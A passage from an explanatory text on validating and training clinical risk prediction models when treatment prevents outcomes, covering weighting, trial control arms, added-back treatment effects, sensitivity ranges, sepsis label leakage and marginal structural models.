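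Pajouheshnia and colleagues also tested these corrections in their 2017 simulation of the effect of ignoring treatment, repeating each of 15 scenarios 10,000 times. In every scenario, they built the model on untreated patients and it was right on average, so the correct O:E was 1.00. The table gives the average O:E for seven of the scenarios, with the standard deviation between repeats for the weighted O:E. Unless noted otherwise, half the patients took a drug that halved their odds of the event.

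| Who took the drug | Treatment ignored | Treated dropped | Untreated weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random half | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 (0.11) |
| More patients as risk rises (the default) | 0.76 | 1.01 | 1.00 (0.13) |
| Three-quarters of patients, drug cuts odds by 70% | 0.49 | 1.00 | 1.00 (0.20) |
| Nearly everyone above 18% risk | 0.72 | 1.01 | 0.98 (0.44) |
| As the default, with a weak hidden factor | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 (0.12) |
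| As the default, with a moderate hidden factor | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.67 (0.10) |
| As the default, with a strong hidden factor | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.38 (0.07) |

Without a hidden factor, dropping the treated patients and weighting both restored the average O:E. Dropping did as well as weighting only because the simulated model was right at every level of risk. The two methods differed slightly in AUC, which in the default scenario was 0.67 before treatment, 0.65 after dropping and 0.66 after weighting.

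The strict threshold violated the positivity assumption. The weighted O:E was close to 1 on average, but its standard deviation was 0.44, so the estimate from a single study could have been far from 1. The weighted AUC was 0.57, worse than the 0.59 from ignoring treatment. Capping the weights at the 98th percentile cut the standard deviation of O:E to 0.17 but raised the AUC only to 0.60.

The hidden factors caused larger errors because the simulated clinicians took them into account and the analyst could not. With the strong factor, weighting gave an O:E of 0.38, so a correct model seemed to predict more than two and a half times as many events as it should. Ignoring treatment would have given 0.76, much closer to the correct value of 1. The strong factor was extreme, since an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of the event by about 6, compared with 1.6 for each of the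 model's predictors. But even the weak factor, which had the same effect as one of those predictors, lowered the weighted O:E to 0.87. Doctors often know something about a patient that is as informative as one more predictor, so an error of this size is plausible in a real study.

The team recommended dropping treated patients if treatment was random, and weighting if it was not, unless positivity fails or a strong unmeasured confounder is likely. They advised against adding treatment to the model as a predictor, because that would test a new model instead of the original.

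### Modelling the outcome instead of the treatment

Boyer and colleagues describe an alternative to weighting that depends on a good model of who has the event rather than of who gets treated. The analyst uses the untreated patients to model the risk of the event from every recorded variable, applies that model to both treated and untreated patients, and compares the results with the original model's predictions. In the invented cohort this gives the same 220 events as weighting, because the untreated risk is 10% for 600 patients and 40% for 400. The two methods give different answers in real data, where analysts have to make assumptions about how dozens of variables combine.

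A doubly robust estimator combines the treatment model and the outcome model, and in large samples it gives the right answer if either is correct. Boyer and colleagues tested this in a simulation that estimated a prediction model's average squared error without treatment. Weighting was off by 4.7% when they misspecified the treatment model, and the outcome-model approach was off by 2.9% when they misspecified the outcome model. The combined estimator was off by at most 0.2% in both cases. They have not yet derived a doubly robust estimator for the calibration curve, so they use weighting for it. None of these methods removes unmeasured confounding.

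Another of their simulations shows that ignoring treatment can lead researchers to choose the wrong model. They compared a model that ignored treatment with one built to predict outcomes without treatment. The model that ignored treatment had the smaller average squared error when judged against the recorded outcomes, 2.9 versus 5.5. But its error was larger, 3.6 versus 1.0, when both models were judged against the outcomes patients would have had without treatment.

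The researchers then applied the methods to an American heart study of 4,149 people who had never taken a statin, among whom there were 288 cardiovascular events. For their model of risk without statins, the estimated AUC was 0.73 from the outcome approach, 0.78 from weighting and 0.75 from the combination, with standard errors of 0.015 to 0.029. These estimates should agree on average if the underlying models are correct, so the researchers concluded that at least one model was probably misspecified, which running only one method would not have revealed. The weighted calibration curve also showed that a standard model, built on the same data but not accounting for statin use, generally underestimated risk without statins.

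### Treatment that starts during follow-up

In the examples so far, clinicians decide on treatment once, at the prediction time. Over a ten-year horizon they decide again at every visit, and their decisions depend on how the patient has been doing. Keogh and van Geloven extended weighting to this situation, for events that can happen at any time:

1. Calculate everyone's untreated risk at the prediction time.
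2. End each patient's record on the day they start the treatment. This is artificial censoring, and the patient counts as untreated until then.
3. At each visit, estimate the chance that a patient with this history stays untreated. A patient's weight at any moment is 1 divided by the product of these chances up to then.
4. Estimate the event rate at the horizon from the weighted records, using a Kaplan–Meier analysis, which allows for records that end at different times. Divide it by the average prediction to get O:E, and repeat within groups of predicted risk to draw a calibration plot.

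In an invented example, a model correctly predicts a two-year untreated risk of 25% for 1,000 similar patients. In the first year, 100 have the event. At a check-up after one year, 300 of the remaining 900 have raised blood pressure. Without treatment, the second-year risk is 30% for these 300 and 10% for the other 600. Doctors treat 200 of the 300. In the second year, the 100 untreated patients with raised blood pressure have 30 events, and the 600 without it have 60.

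| Method | Estimated two-year risk | O:E |
|---|---|---|
| Drop everyone who was ever treated | 23.8% | 0.95 |
| End records at treatment, no weights | 21.6% | 0.86 |
| End records at treatment, with weights | 25.0% | 1.00 |

The 100 untreated patients with raised blood pressure had a one-in-three chance of staying untreated, so from the check-up onwards each has a weight of 3. The patients who had the event in the first year keep a weight of 1, because no doctor had yet decided whether to treat them. Weights based only on the first visit would not have helped, because the rise in blood pressure that prompted treatment came after that visit.

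The method needs consistency, positivity and no unmeasured confounding at every visit, as well as correct models for the weights. The validation data must include the dates on which patients started and stopped treatment, and the later measurements that influenced those decisions, but many datasets contain only the model's predictors and the final outcome. When Keogh and van Geloven broke one assumption at a time in simulations, their measures were biased, and O:E was sometimes more biased than discrimination. In 58 of 64 comparisons, their measures were still less biased than those calculated only in never-treated patients.

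They also applied the method to 43,190 Americans waiting for a liver transplant. The event was death, or removal from the list because of worsening health, within three years. Their model predicted an average risk of 54.1% without a transplant, and the weighted O:E was 0.983. The calibration plot showed some overfitting that the O:E did not reveal: low predicted risks were too low and high ones were too high. They tested the model on a random 30% of the patients from the same registry, so the result shows that the method can be used but not how the model would perform elsewhere.

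### Using a trial's control arm

A randomised trial assigns treatment by chance, so the control arm needs no weights to correct for how doctors choose patients. The analyst applies the model to every patient in the control arm at randomisation, counts their events, and calculates O:E as usual.

This assumes that control patients did not start the treatment anyway. If they did, the analyst can end their records at that point and weight the rest, but this again relies on assumptions that randomisation had made unnecessary. The trial's patients must also resemble those for whom doctors will use the model. Keogh and van Geloven note that trials often have strict entry criteria, few patients and short follow-up, and a three-year trial provides little evidence about a ten-year prediction.

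*Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) argues that a trial is sometimes the only practical option. Many hospitals assign help by a fixed rule, such as making a follow-up call to every patient who scores above 10 on a readmission index. Weighting is impossible under such a rule, because there are no uncalled patients above the threshold. A hospital could stop the calls for a while, but it would have to find other work for the staff who make them. In a trial, the staff keep making calls, but to a random selection of patients.

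Using the control arm alone wastes the rest of the trial, so Chen and colleagues looked for a way to use both arms. They concentrated on the AUC. The obvious approach is to calculate it in each arm and take the average, weighted by the size of the arms. They prove that this average is biased, and that the true AUC without treatment exceeds it by:

α × (true AUC − 0.5) − β × σ

Here α = π·τ·(1 − μ₀ − μ₁) ÷ (μ₁·(1 − μ₁)) and β = π ÷ (μ₁·(1 − μ₁)), where π is the share of patients in the treatment arm, μ₀ and μ₁ are the event rates in the control and treatment arms, and τ = μ₁ − μ₀. The last term, σ, is the covariance between a patient's rank in the model's predictions and the change the treatment causes in that patient's risk. This change is negative if the treatment helps.

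The size of the bias depends on whom the treatment helps. In the earlier cohort, where untreated risks were spread evenly from 0 to 40%, the true AUC was 0.71. In a trial with equal arms, the average AUC of the two arms is 0.70 if the treatment halves everyone's risk, but 0.66 if it halves only risks above 20%. The formula also shows that averaging favours a model that gives high predictions to the patients whom the treatment helps least, because their events still happen. Averaging can therefore rank a worse model above a better one.

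To remove the bias, Chen and colleagues use two methods to estimate what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment. The first uses the control arm to estimate each treated patient's untreated risk, so a patient with a risk of 30% counts as 0.3 of an event and 0.7 of a non-event. The second adds the estimated risk reduction from treatment to the patient's observed outcome, so a patient who had no event but whose risk fell by 10 percentage points counts as 0.1 of an event. They average the AUCs from the two methods and combine the result with the control arm's AUC.

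One test of the new method used a trial of phone calls to 1,518 patients discharged from a Michigan hospital, 58% of whom received calls. The hospital wanted to know whether a newer model predicted readmission better than its existing index. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the control-arm method needed more than 1,000 patients (423 of them controls), simple averaging needed nearly 500, and the new method needed about 200. A separate test used 15,806 patients with urinary infections, for whom laboratory tests showed the outcome under either of two antibiotics. In samples of 1,000 patients or fewer, the new method ranked competing models better than the control arm alone did, while simple averaging ranked them worse. The gain depends on how well the analyst can estimate the untreated risks and the treatment effects, which is hard in a small trial.

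The paper does not test calibration, and the treated arm adds much less information about O:E. Suppose 100 of 500 control patients and 50 of 500 treated patients have the event. Treatment then lowers the estimated risk by 10 percentage points, and adding that back to the treated arm's 10% gives 20%, the control arm's rate. The treated patients add information about average calibration only through differences in their predictors, or if the treatment effect is estimated from other trials.

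### Adding back a known treatment effect

If trials have measured the treatment effect, an analyst can add back the events that treatment prevented, as with the Kaiser cohort. In the invented cohort, this raises the treated patients' events from 65 to 130 and the total to 220, so O:E is 1.00. Doing the same within each risk group gives a corrected calibration plot.

The result does not depend on how clinicians chose patients. In the version where they treated the sickest, the treated patients have 72.5 events on average and the untreated ones have 75, which again gives 220, whereas weighting gave 160. The method also works under a strict treatment threshold, because it needs no untreated high-risk patients. But it assumes that the treatment effect from the trial holds for these patients, who may be older than the trial's participants or take the drug less regularly.

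For long horizons, the correction has to allow for when each patient started treatment. Xu, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment*, did this with the records of 1,678,727 people in England, 237,806 of whom started a statin during follow-up. They assumed from trials that statins lower the rate of cardiovascular events by 25%. On a statin, a patient therefore uses up risk at three-quarters of the normal speed, and an event after the start date would have come sooner without the drug. If t is the recorded time of the event, s is the time at which the patient started the statin, and v describes how the event rate changes over time, the time without the statin is:

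t* = [s^v + 0.75 × (t^v − s^v)]^(1/v)

The paper prints exp(0.75) instead of 0.75, which must be a slip because it would make events come later without the drug. With a constant event rate, v is 1. A man who started a statin after four years and had a heart attack after 11 would have had it after 4 + 0.75 × 7 = 9.25 years without the drug, so the correction moves his heart attack to within ten years. The formula also shortens the records of people who had no event. Someone who started a statin after four years and had no event by ten years counts as event-free for only 8.5 years.

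Xu and colleagues used the same 25% to build a model of risk without statins, and it was generally well calibrated against the corrected records. Its predictions were modestly higher than those of a model that ignored later statins. The average predicted risk for 65-year-old men rose from 17.3% to 18.5%, and the share of all men above the 10% treatment threshold rose from 55.6% to 57.1%.

Sperrin and colleagues, in their commentary on the paper, called this validation partly self-fulfilling because the model and the corrected records assume the same treatment effect. If statins had cut these patients' risk by only 15%, the model's predictions and the corrected event rates would both have been too high, and the calibration plot would still have looked good. The objection is weaker for a model built on people who never had access to the drug, because the assumed effect is then used only in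 the correction. A wrong value would show up as miscalibration, although the analyst could not tell whether the error came from the assumed effect or the model. Sperrin and colleagues recommended using the method alongside others that estimate the treatment effect from the cohort itself.

The two approaches can disagree. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* tested cardiovascular models on the records of 4 million British patients, keeping half for evaluation. When the researchers added back the effects of statins and blood-pressure drugs, their preferred model was almost perfectly calibrated, with an average gap of 0.1 percentage points between predicted and observed risk. With Keogh and van Geloven's method, the same model looked miscalibrated, in the same direction for men and women.

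They then looked for the reason and found that a few patients had enormous weights, so the weighted sample carried only a small fraction of the information in the full one. They also estimated the drugs' effects under the same assumptions, and the effects came out reversed. Trials have established that these drugs prevent heart attacks, so the data probably lacked something that influenced doctors' decisions. This is a good reason to distrust the weighted result, but it does not confirm the other result, which assumed the drug effects from the start.

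Any analyst who uses weights can run the same check. If the weighted data do not roughly reproduce an effect that trials have measured, analysts should not use the weights to judge whether a model is wrong.

### Reporting a range

An analyst who cannot rule out unmeasured confounding can still show how the result changes with the amount of confounding. In the cohort in which clinicians treated the sickest patients, let k be the treated patients' untreated risk divided by that of untreated patients with the same prediction. Weighting assumes that k is 1. The untreated patients had 75 events. Without the drug, the 400 treated patients would have had 85 events if k were 1, and 85k events in general. They had 72.5 events with the drug, so each value of k also implies a particular drug effect.

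| k | O:E without treatment | Relative risk reduction this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 15% |
| 1.25 | 0.82 | 32% |
| 1.5 | 0.92 | 43% |
| 1.75 | 1.02 | 51% |
| 2.0 | 1.11 | 57% |

The model is right if k is about 1.7. An analyst can judge whether that is plausible by comparing it with the effect of the recorded factors. *Calibrated sensitivity models* (2024) describes the usual practice, in which researchers leave out a recorded variable, see how much confounding that creates, and use the result to judge how much confounding a missing variable might cause. The paper proposes building this comparison into the analysis by limiting the unmeasured confounding to a chosen multiple of the measured confounding. If leaving out the strongest recorded factor gave a k of 1.3, for example, the hidden factor would have to be about twice as strong to give 1.7.

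The last column of the table is often more useful. If trials show that the drug cuts risk by about half, the weighted O:E of 0.73 cannot be right, because it implies a reduction of only 15%. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* suggests repeating the validation with effects 10% or 20% larger and smaller than the main estimate. Here, assuming a reduction of 40% instead of 50% gives an O:E of 0.89, and assuming 60% gives 1.16. If the confidence interval from the trials is wider than the range tested, it is a better guide to which effects to try.

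Older records can narrow the range too. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2024) uses data from before a treatment became available, assuming that patients with the same characteristics had the same untreated risk before and after. Suppose high-risk patients had a 40% event rate just before a drug became available. If 100 of 400 such patients now go untreated and have a 25% event rate, the 300 treated patients must have an untreated risk of 45%. The assumption is reasonable over a few months but not over a decade, as the falling rates of heart disease in England show.

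Without any of this information, and assuming the drug never causes an event, O:E could be anywhere from 0.67 (the uncorrected value), if the drug prevented no events, to 2.16, if all 400 treated patients would have had the event without it.

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) recommends publishing bounds on a model's performance, along with the assumed limits on unmeasured confounding and the reasons for choosing them. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023) does this compactly by plotting a model's prediction error, with confidence intervals, against the assumed strength of the violation, so readers can choose the value they believe. A validation study could plot O:E against k or against the treatment's effect in the same way. It should also give the uncorrected O:E, the number of patients who started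 treatment, and the largest weights. In a small cohort, the confidence intervals matter as much as the assumptions, since chance alone gave the weighted O:E in the first example a standard error of 0.10.

If the range includes 1, the study has not shown that the model overestimates untreated risk, however low the uncorrected O:E is. In the invented cohort, the uncorrected O:E was 0.67 but the range was 0.89 to 1.16, so an analyst should not recalibrate the model. For the PCE's top risk band in the Kaiser study, the whole range (0.54 to 0.59) is far below 1.

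## Choosing training labels for patients who were treated

Model developers face the same missing outcomes as the people who test the model, and they need a label for every patient in the training data. A patient who started a treatment and then had no event is labeled "no event", whether they were at low risk all along or at high risk until the treatment prevented the event. A model trained on such labels learns whom clinicians treated as well as who was ill.

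Suppose 200 patients in a hospital's records had an untreated risk of 40%. Clinicians gave a drug that halves risk to 160 of them, chosen at random. The treated patients had 32 events and the other 40 had 16, so 48 of the 200 (24%) have the label "event". Another 200 patients had an untreated risk of 25% and did not take the drug. They had 50 events, so 25% of them have the label. A model trained on these labels ranks the second group as higher risk than the first, although its untreated risk is lower.

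Suppose another hospital has 400 similar patients and enough of the drug for 200. If it follows the model and treats the 25% group, it will have about 105 events, compared with 90 if it treats the 40% group. The ranking reverses only when clinicians treat more than three-quarters of the high-risk group, but the predictions are already too low when they treat half, because the label rate is then 30% instead of 40%.

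### Asthma and pneumonia

A well-known case of this error is a pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a low risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the American project in the 1990s that produced it, which trained several kinds of model to predict death and help doctors decide whom to treat at home. One model was a set of readable rules, including a rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble earlier and seek help sooner. If the hospital sent them home, they would keep that advantage but lose the benefit of intensive care.

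The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma rule, although nobody could inspect them to confirm it. Possible fixes were to retrain without the asthma patients, to remove asthma as a predictor, or to change the label of every asthma patient to "died". Without the asthma patients, the model has no data on how asthma affects risk. Without the predictor, it gives asthma patients roughly the same risk as similar patients who don't have asthma, which is too low for an asthma patient who is sent home. Changing the labels treats intensive care as equivalent to death, as Caruana and colleagues point out.

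The researchers rejected the neural networks mainly because they could not tell what else in the models needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have done well because of intensive treatment. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, where they could see and change the weight for asthma.

For the 2015 paper, the researchers trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 pneumonia patients, 10.9% of whom had died. It had an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, and each predictor's contribution to risk could be plotted as a curve. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain did too, and the researchers suspected the same cause. An expert can delete or redraw a misleading curve, but has to guess the correct size of the effect because the labels don't contain it.

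Treatment can also cause sudden jumps in these curves. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* describes a jump in the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, in pneumonia data from 1989. Untreated risk probably rises smoothly with this measure, so a jump suggests that clinicians change treatment at a particular value. Looking for jumps is an easy check on any model with readable curves, though it will miss a treatment that clinicians use gradually more often as risk rises.

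### Labelling rules

The table shows the risk a model would estimate for the 200 high-risk patients under five labelling rules. In the middle column, clinicians chose the 160 treated patients at random. In the last column, they chose the sicker ones, using signs that nobody recorded, so the risk without treatment was 45% for the treated patients and 20% for the other 40. The correct estimate is 40% in both columns, and the estimate for the comparison group is 25% under every rule.

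| Rule for the treated patients | Treated at random | Sicker patients treated |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the recorded label | 24% | 22% |
| Drop them, or end their records at treatment | 40% | 20% |
| Drop only those who had no event | 67% | 58% |
| Count the treatment as an event | 88% | 84% |
| Add back the events that the drug prevented | 40% | 40% |

Keeping the recorded label is correct for a model of risk under current care, as long as the next hospital treats similar patients the same way. It also does little harm when treatment is rare. If clinicians had treated only 10 of the 200 patients, the label rate would be 39%. When a treatment is common and effective, the recorded label is wrong for a model that will help decide who gets that treatment.

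Dropping the treated patients gives the right answer if treatment was random among patients with the same predictors. If clinicians treated the sicker ones, the estimate is 20%, and the ranking reverses again. Dropping treated patients also leaves only 40 of the 200, so even with random treatment the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 55%. When treatment starts during follow-up, developers should end each patient's record at that point and apply weights, as they would in a validation study.

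A variant is to drop treated patients only if they had no event. Dyagilev and Saria (2015) did this in *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions* when they trained a model to predict septic shock. They left out patients who received a rapid infusion of fluid and did not go into shock, because the fluid might have prevented it, but kept those who did go into shock. The reasoning is sensible for each patient, but the method inflates the estimated risk of any group that clinicians treat often, because it keeps every treated patient who had an event and removes every treated patient who didn't. Here it gives an estimated risk of 67%.

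Counting a treatment as an event works when clinicians start the treatment only if the event is about to happen. Otherwise, the model predicts who will be prescribed the treatment. In the ten American hospitals studied by Gunaratne and colleagues, doctors ordered drugs to prevent blood clots for 30% of patients in the lowest risk band, whose predicted risk of a clot was below 0.75%. A model that counted each order as a clot would give those patients a risk of at least 30%.

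The last rule adds back the 32 events that the drug prevented, as in validation. Each patient needs a training label, so developers can count each of the 128 treated patients who had no event as a quarter of an event. The group then has 80 events, or 40%. The result again depends on the assumed effect. If the drug cut risk by 30% and the developers assumed 50%, they would get 53%.

### Training on treated patients and testing on them

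Later treatment prevents some events, so a model underestimates untreated risk if its training data include treated patients, and appears to overestimate risk if its validation data include them. In the example, the 200 high-risk patients would have had 80 events without the drug, which prevented 32 and left 48. A model trained on this group predicts a risk of 24%, or 48 events. In a hospital that treated nobody, 200 such patients would have 80 events, an O:E ratio of 1.67. A model trained on untreated patients correctly predicts an untreated risk of 40%, or 80 events. When it is tested on the partly treated group, which had 48 events, its O:E ratio is 0.60.

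As with QRISK3, testing the model on data from the same setting does not reveal the error. The O:E ratio in such a test is 1.00, even though the model predicts a 24% risk for patients whose untreated risk is 40%.

*Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in* (2018) simulated a trial that randomly assigned half the patients to a treatment, and 10% of the treated patients later stopped taking it. A model trained only on the untreated patients overestimated risk in the trial population as a whole. A model trained on all patients without accounting for treatment underestimated the risk of untreated patients.

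### Sepsis labels that include treatment

No single test shows that a patient has sepsis, a dangerous whole-body reaction to infection, so researchers infer the label from hospital records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) used a common definition called Sepsis-3 in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Under this definition, a patient has sepsis if a doctor suspected an infection and the patient's organs began to fail at around the same time. A doctor is presumed to have suspected an infection if the records show a culture of blood or another body fluid and at least two doses of antibiotics.

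Antibiotics are therefore part of the label. This excludes septic patients who were never treated, but can include patients who received antibiotics as a precaution and whose organs failed for another reason. If doctors treat an infection early enough to prevent organ failure, the patient is labeled as not having had sepsis. A model trained on this label learns partly to predict which patients doctors suspect of having an infection.

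The choice of definition greatly changes the number of events. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and colleagues applied three definitions to 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham. Two, Sepsis-3 and a surveillance definition used by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), include antibiotics in their criteria. The third, SEP-1, is from a government quality measure and relies on abnormal vital signs, blood tests and organ failure.

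| Definition | Sepsis cases | AUC of the model | O:E for a model with the right Sepsis-3 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| CDC surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 0.41 |

The last column is calculated from the case counts. A model that predicted the correct number of Sepsis-3 cases would appear to overestimate risk by a factor of about 2.5 if it were tested on SEP-1 labels in the same patients receiving the same care. An analyst can attribute a low O:E in a sepsis model to treatment only if the training and validation labels match.

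The timing of the label matters as much as its content. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the first version of a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a maker of hospital record systems, on 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. The model updates its score every 20 minutes, and antibiotics are among its predictors. The researchers compared three cut-off times, using the highest score before the cut-off for each stay.

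| Scores counted until | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| The patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| The first order suggesting that a doctor suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The orders in the last row were for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which rises in severe sepsis. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, the first such order came before the patient met the criteria. Before that order, the model's predictions were no better than chance. Much of its apparent skill came from signs that doctors were already acting, a problem called label leakage.

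Leakage probably does not explain the whole fall from 0.62 to 0.47. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used no doctors' orders, and its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, more than half the other model's drop. Both models had less information early in a stay.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals train on their own records with Sepsis-3 labels. Dutta and colleagues repeated the test on this version and concluded that it did not perform significantly worse before treatment. For the Sepsis-3 and CDC labels, the AUC was no lower when they counted only scores from before the first order for cultures or antibiotics. This was almost inevitable, because they already set the Sepsis-3 onset time at the culture or the antibiotics, and the CDC onset time also depended on them. Lactate tests do not determine the Sepsis-3 onset time, and when they counted only scores from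 before the first lactate order, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

Wong and colleagues provide better evidence for the new version. They first timed sepsis from when a patient had met all the Sepsis-3 criteria, then moved that time back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Across four health systems and 227,091 hospital visits, the AUC fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. However, the model was sending alerts to clinicians during the study. If an alert led a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the model helped to create the label it predicted.

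A model that predicts the label well may still warn too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. The model that Dutta and colleagues tested gave a median warning of 3.4 hours at a threshold that caught 82% of cases. Clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when reading a case description than when working on a busy ward, so the gap in practice is probably smaller.

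Developers can instead use the doctor's decision to treat as the label. *Machine Learning Models for Analysis of Vital Signs Dynamics* describes a model that uses three routine measurements to predict sepsis four hours before the attending physician decides to start antibiotics. A correct warning then comes early enough to be useful. But the model cannot learn to find the cases that doctors miss, and it will learn to flag patients like those who were given antibiotics unnecessarily.

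### Models that predict risk under a chosen treatment

Developers can avoid choosing one label for treated patients by including the treatment in the model. The simplest method is to add a predictor for whether the patient is being treated at the prediction time, as in the New Zealand model PREDICT. In the 2018 simulation, this worked when the trial assigned treatment at random. It failed when clinicians treated higher-risk patients and could start treatment later, because a patient untreated at the prediction time might not stay untreated.

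A marginal structural model handles both problems. Pate and colleagues used one to separate the effect of statins from falling disease rates. To build a prediction model this way, developers:

1. Estimate, at each visit, the chance that a patient would receive the treatment they actually received, given their earlier treatment and their predictors at the start.
2. Estimate the same chance again, adding every measurement taken since the start.
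3. Divide the result of step 1 by the result of step 2, and multiply these ratios across visits to get the patient's weight. Patients whose treatment was surprising given their recent results count for more.
4. Fit a model of the event to the weighted data, using the starting predictors and the full treatment history.
5. Set the treatment history to "never treated" to predict a new patient's untreated risk.

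Treated patients stay in the data, and the model estimates the treatment's effect from them. The method still assumes no unmeasured confounding.

The researchers compared this method with three others in simulated cohorts of 10,000 patients, each with one risk factor and one treatment that could start at either of two visits. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times and tested the models on 100,000 new patients who never received treatment. When clinicians treated higher-risk patients more often, only the marginal structural model was well calibrated. The next table shows how many untreated patients would have a predicted risk above 40%, the threshold for starting treatment, under each model in a scenario where half the patients were on treatment at each visit and the treatment did not change the risk factor.

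| Model | Patients above the threshold |
|---|---|
| Ignores treatment | 2.9% |
| Trained on patients untreated at the start | 14.9% |
| Includes treatment at the start as a predictor | 15.1% |
| Marginal structural model | 29.2% |

The difference was smaller in real data from British records, where 5.7% of patients started a statin during follow-up. With a model that did not account for these later statins, 22.6% of patients had a predicted ten-year cardiovascular risk above 10%, compared with 26.2% with the marginal structural model.

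Even the higher estimate of untreated risk may be too low. The model estimated that statins cut the odds of an event by only about 10%, while trials suggest a reduction in risk of 20% to 30%. Part of the difference may arise because the analysis counted patients who stopped the drug as still taking it. But doctors may also have prescribed statins to patients who were sicker in ways the records did not show. In that case, untreated patients were healthier than their records suggested, and the model underestimates untreated risk.

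More recent work takes the treatment effect from trials. Xu and colleagues did this for statins in 2021. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) extends the idea to patients who return for repeated assessments and have several possible treatments. The researchers built five models of ten-year cardiovascular risk and illustrated them with an invented patient, a 65-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes, raised cholesterol and a systolic blood pressure of 140.

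| Model | Jane's risk without blood-pressure drugs | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, treatment as a predictor | 15.3% | 17.7% |
| Treatment effect fixed from trials | 17.3% | 12.8% |
| The same, using blood pressure before treatment | 17.5% | 13.0% |
| Treatment acts through risk factors | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| Ordinary model at the first visit, trial effects afterwards | 16.9% | 10.7% |

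As with PREDICT, the ordinary model wrongly suggests that the drugs would raise Jane's risk. Fixing the drugs' effect at the value found in trials corrects this, but causes a new problem at the next visit. Suppose Jane takes the drugs and her blood pressure falls to 120 within three months. The model then gives her a risk of 11.1% with the drugs and 15.0% without them, although nothing else about her has changed. It counts the benefit twice, once for taking the drugs and again for her lower blood pressure.

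The model in the third row avoids this by always using her last blood pressure before treatment, so her predictions stay at 17.5% and 13.0%. But that reading was missing for 37% of women and 34% of men who were already on the drugs when they entered the study, so the researchers had to estimate it.

The last two models can handle many treatments, including diet and exercise. They represent each treatment by its effect on blood pressure, cholesterol and weight, and take the effects of those risk factors on heart disease from published studies. The figures in the table assume that the drugs lower Jane's blood pressure to 120. If it only falls to 130, the model in the fourth row predicts 15.0%. These models assume that if two treatments lower blood pressure by the same amount, that reduction prevents the same number of events, which may not be true.

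Fixing so many effects worsened calibration. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was 0.5 percentage points for the model in the fourth row and 0.1 for each of the others. The last model recovers the accuracy by using an ordinary prediction model at the first visit and applying the fixed effects only to later changes. This requires the clinic to keep the patient's original measurements, and its predictions depend on the first visit. The researchers recommend the simpler designs when there are only a few treatments with known effects.

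These calibration figures, like those in Xu and colleagues' validation, do not test the treatment effects. The models are most useful for treatments that large trials have already studied.

### Ranking severity without outcome labels

Dyagilev and Saria avoided outcome labels almost entirely. Clinicians find it hard to assign a number to how ill a patient is, but they can often say which of two patients is sicker, or whether one patient is worse than yesterday. Dyagilev and Saria trained a severity score on these comparisons, penalizing it for ordering a pair wrongly or changing too sharply over a short time. Treated patients pose no special problem, because each comparison concerns how ill the patient was at the time, not what happened next.

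They first tested the idea on an invented disease. Each simulated patient had either a rising temperature or a rising white blood cell count, and died if that measure reached the top of a ten-step scale. Treatment returned a severely ill patient to a safe level. They compared their scores with a logistic regression trained on deaths, using 1,000 patients for training and 1,000 for testing. The percentages are the chance that a severely ill patient was treated at each time step.

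| Treatment in the training data | Treatment in the test data | AUC, trained on deaths | AUC, trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| High temperature, 30% | None | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| High temperature, 30% | High white cell count, 30% | 0.51 | 0.98 |

The last column is for the simpler of their two scores. When the treatment policy changed completely, the model trained on deaths was no better than chance. But the test favours the ranking method, because the researchers ordered the pairs by temperature and white cell count, the two measurements that determined who died, whereas real clinicians would make mistakes.

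They also trained scores on the records of 16,234 intensive care patients, ordering the pairs by the stages of sepsis in a clinical guideline. The scores ordered new pairs correctly 86% to 95% of the time, compared with 63% to 68% for three standard severity scores. For predicting septic shock, their AUCs were 0.84 to 0.88, similar to the 0.86 of a model trained directly on shock. But the training and test patients came from the same hospital, so these results do not show that the scores would perform as well under a different treatment policy. The guideline also gave a stage for fewer than 40% of the entries in an average patient's record.

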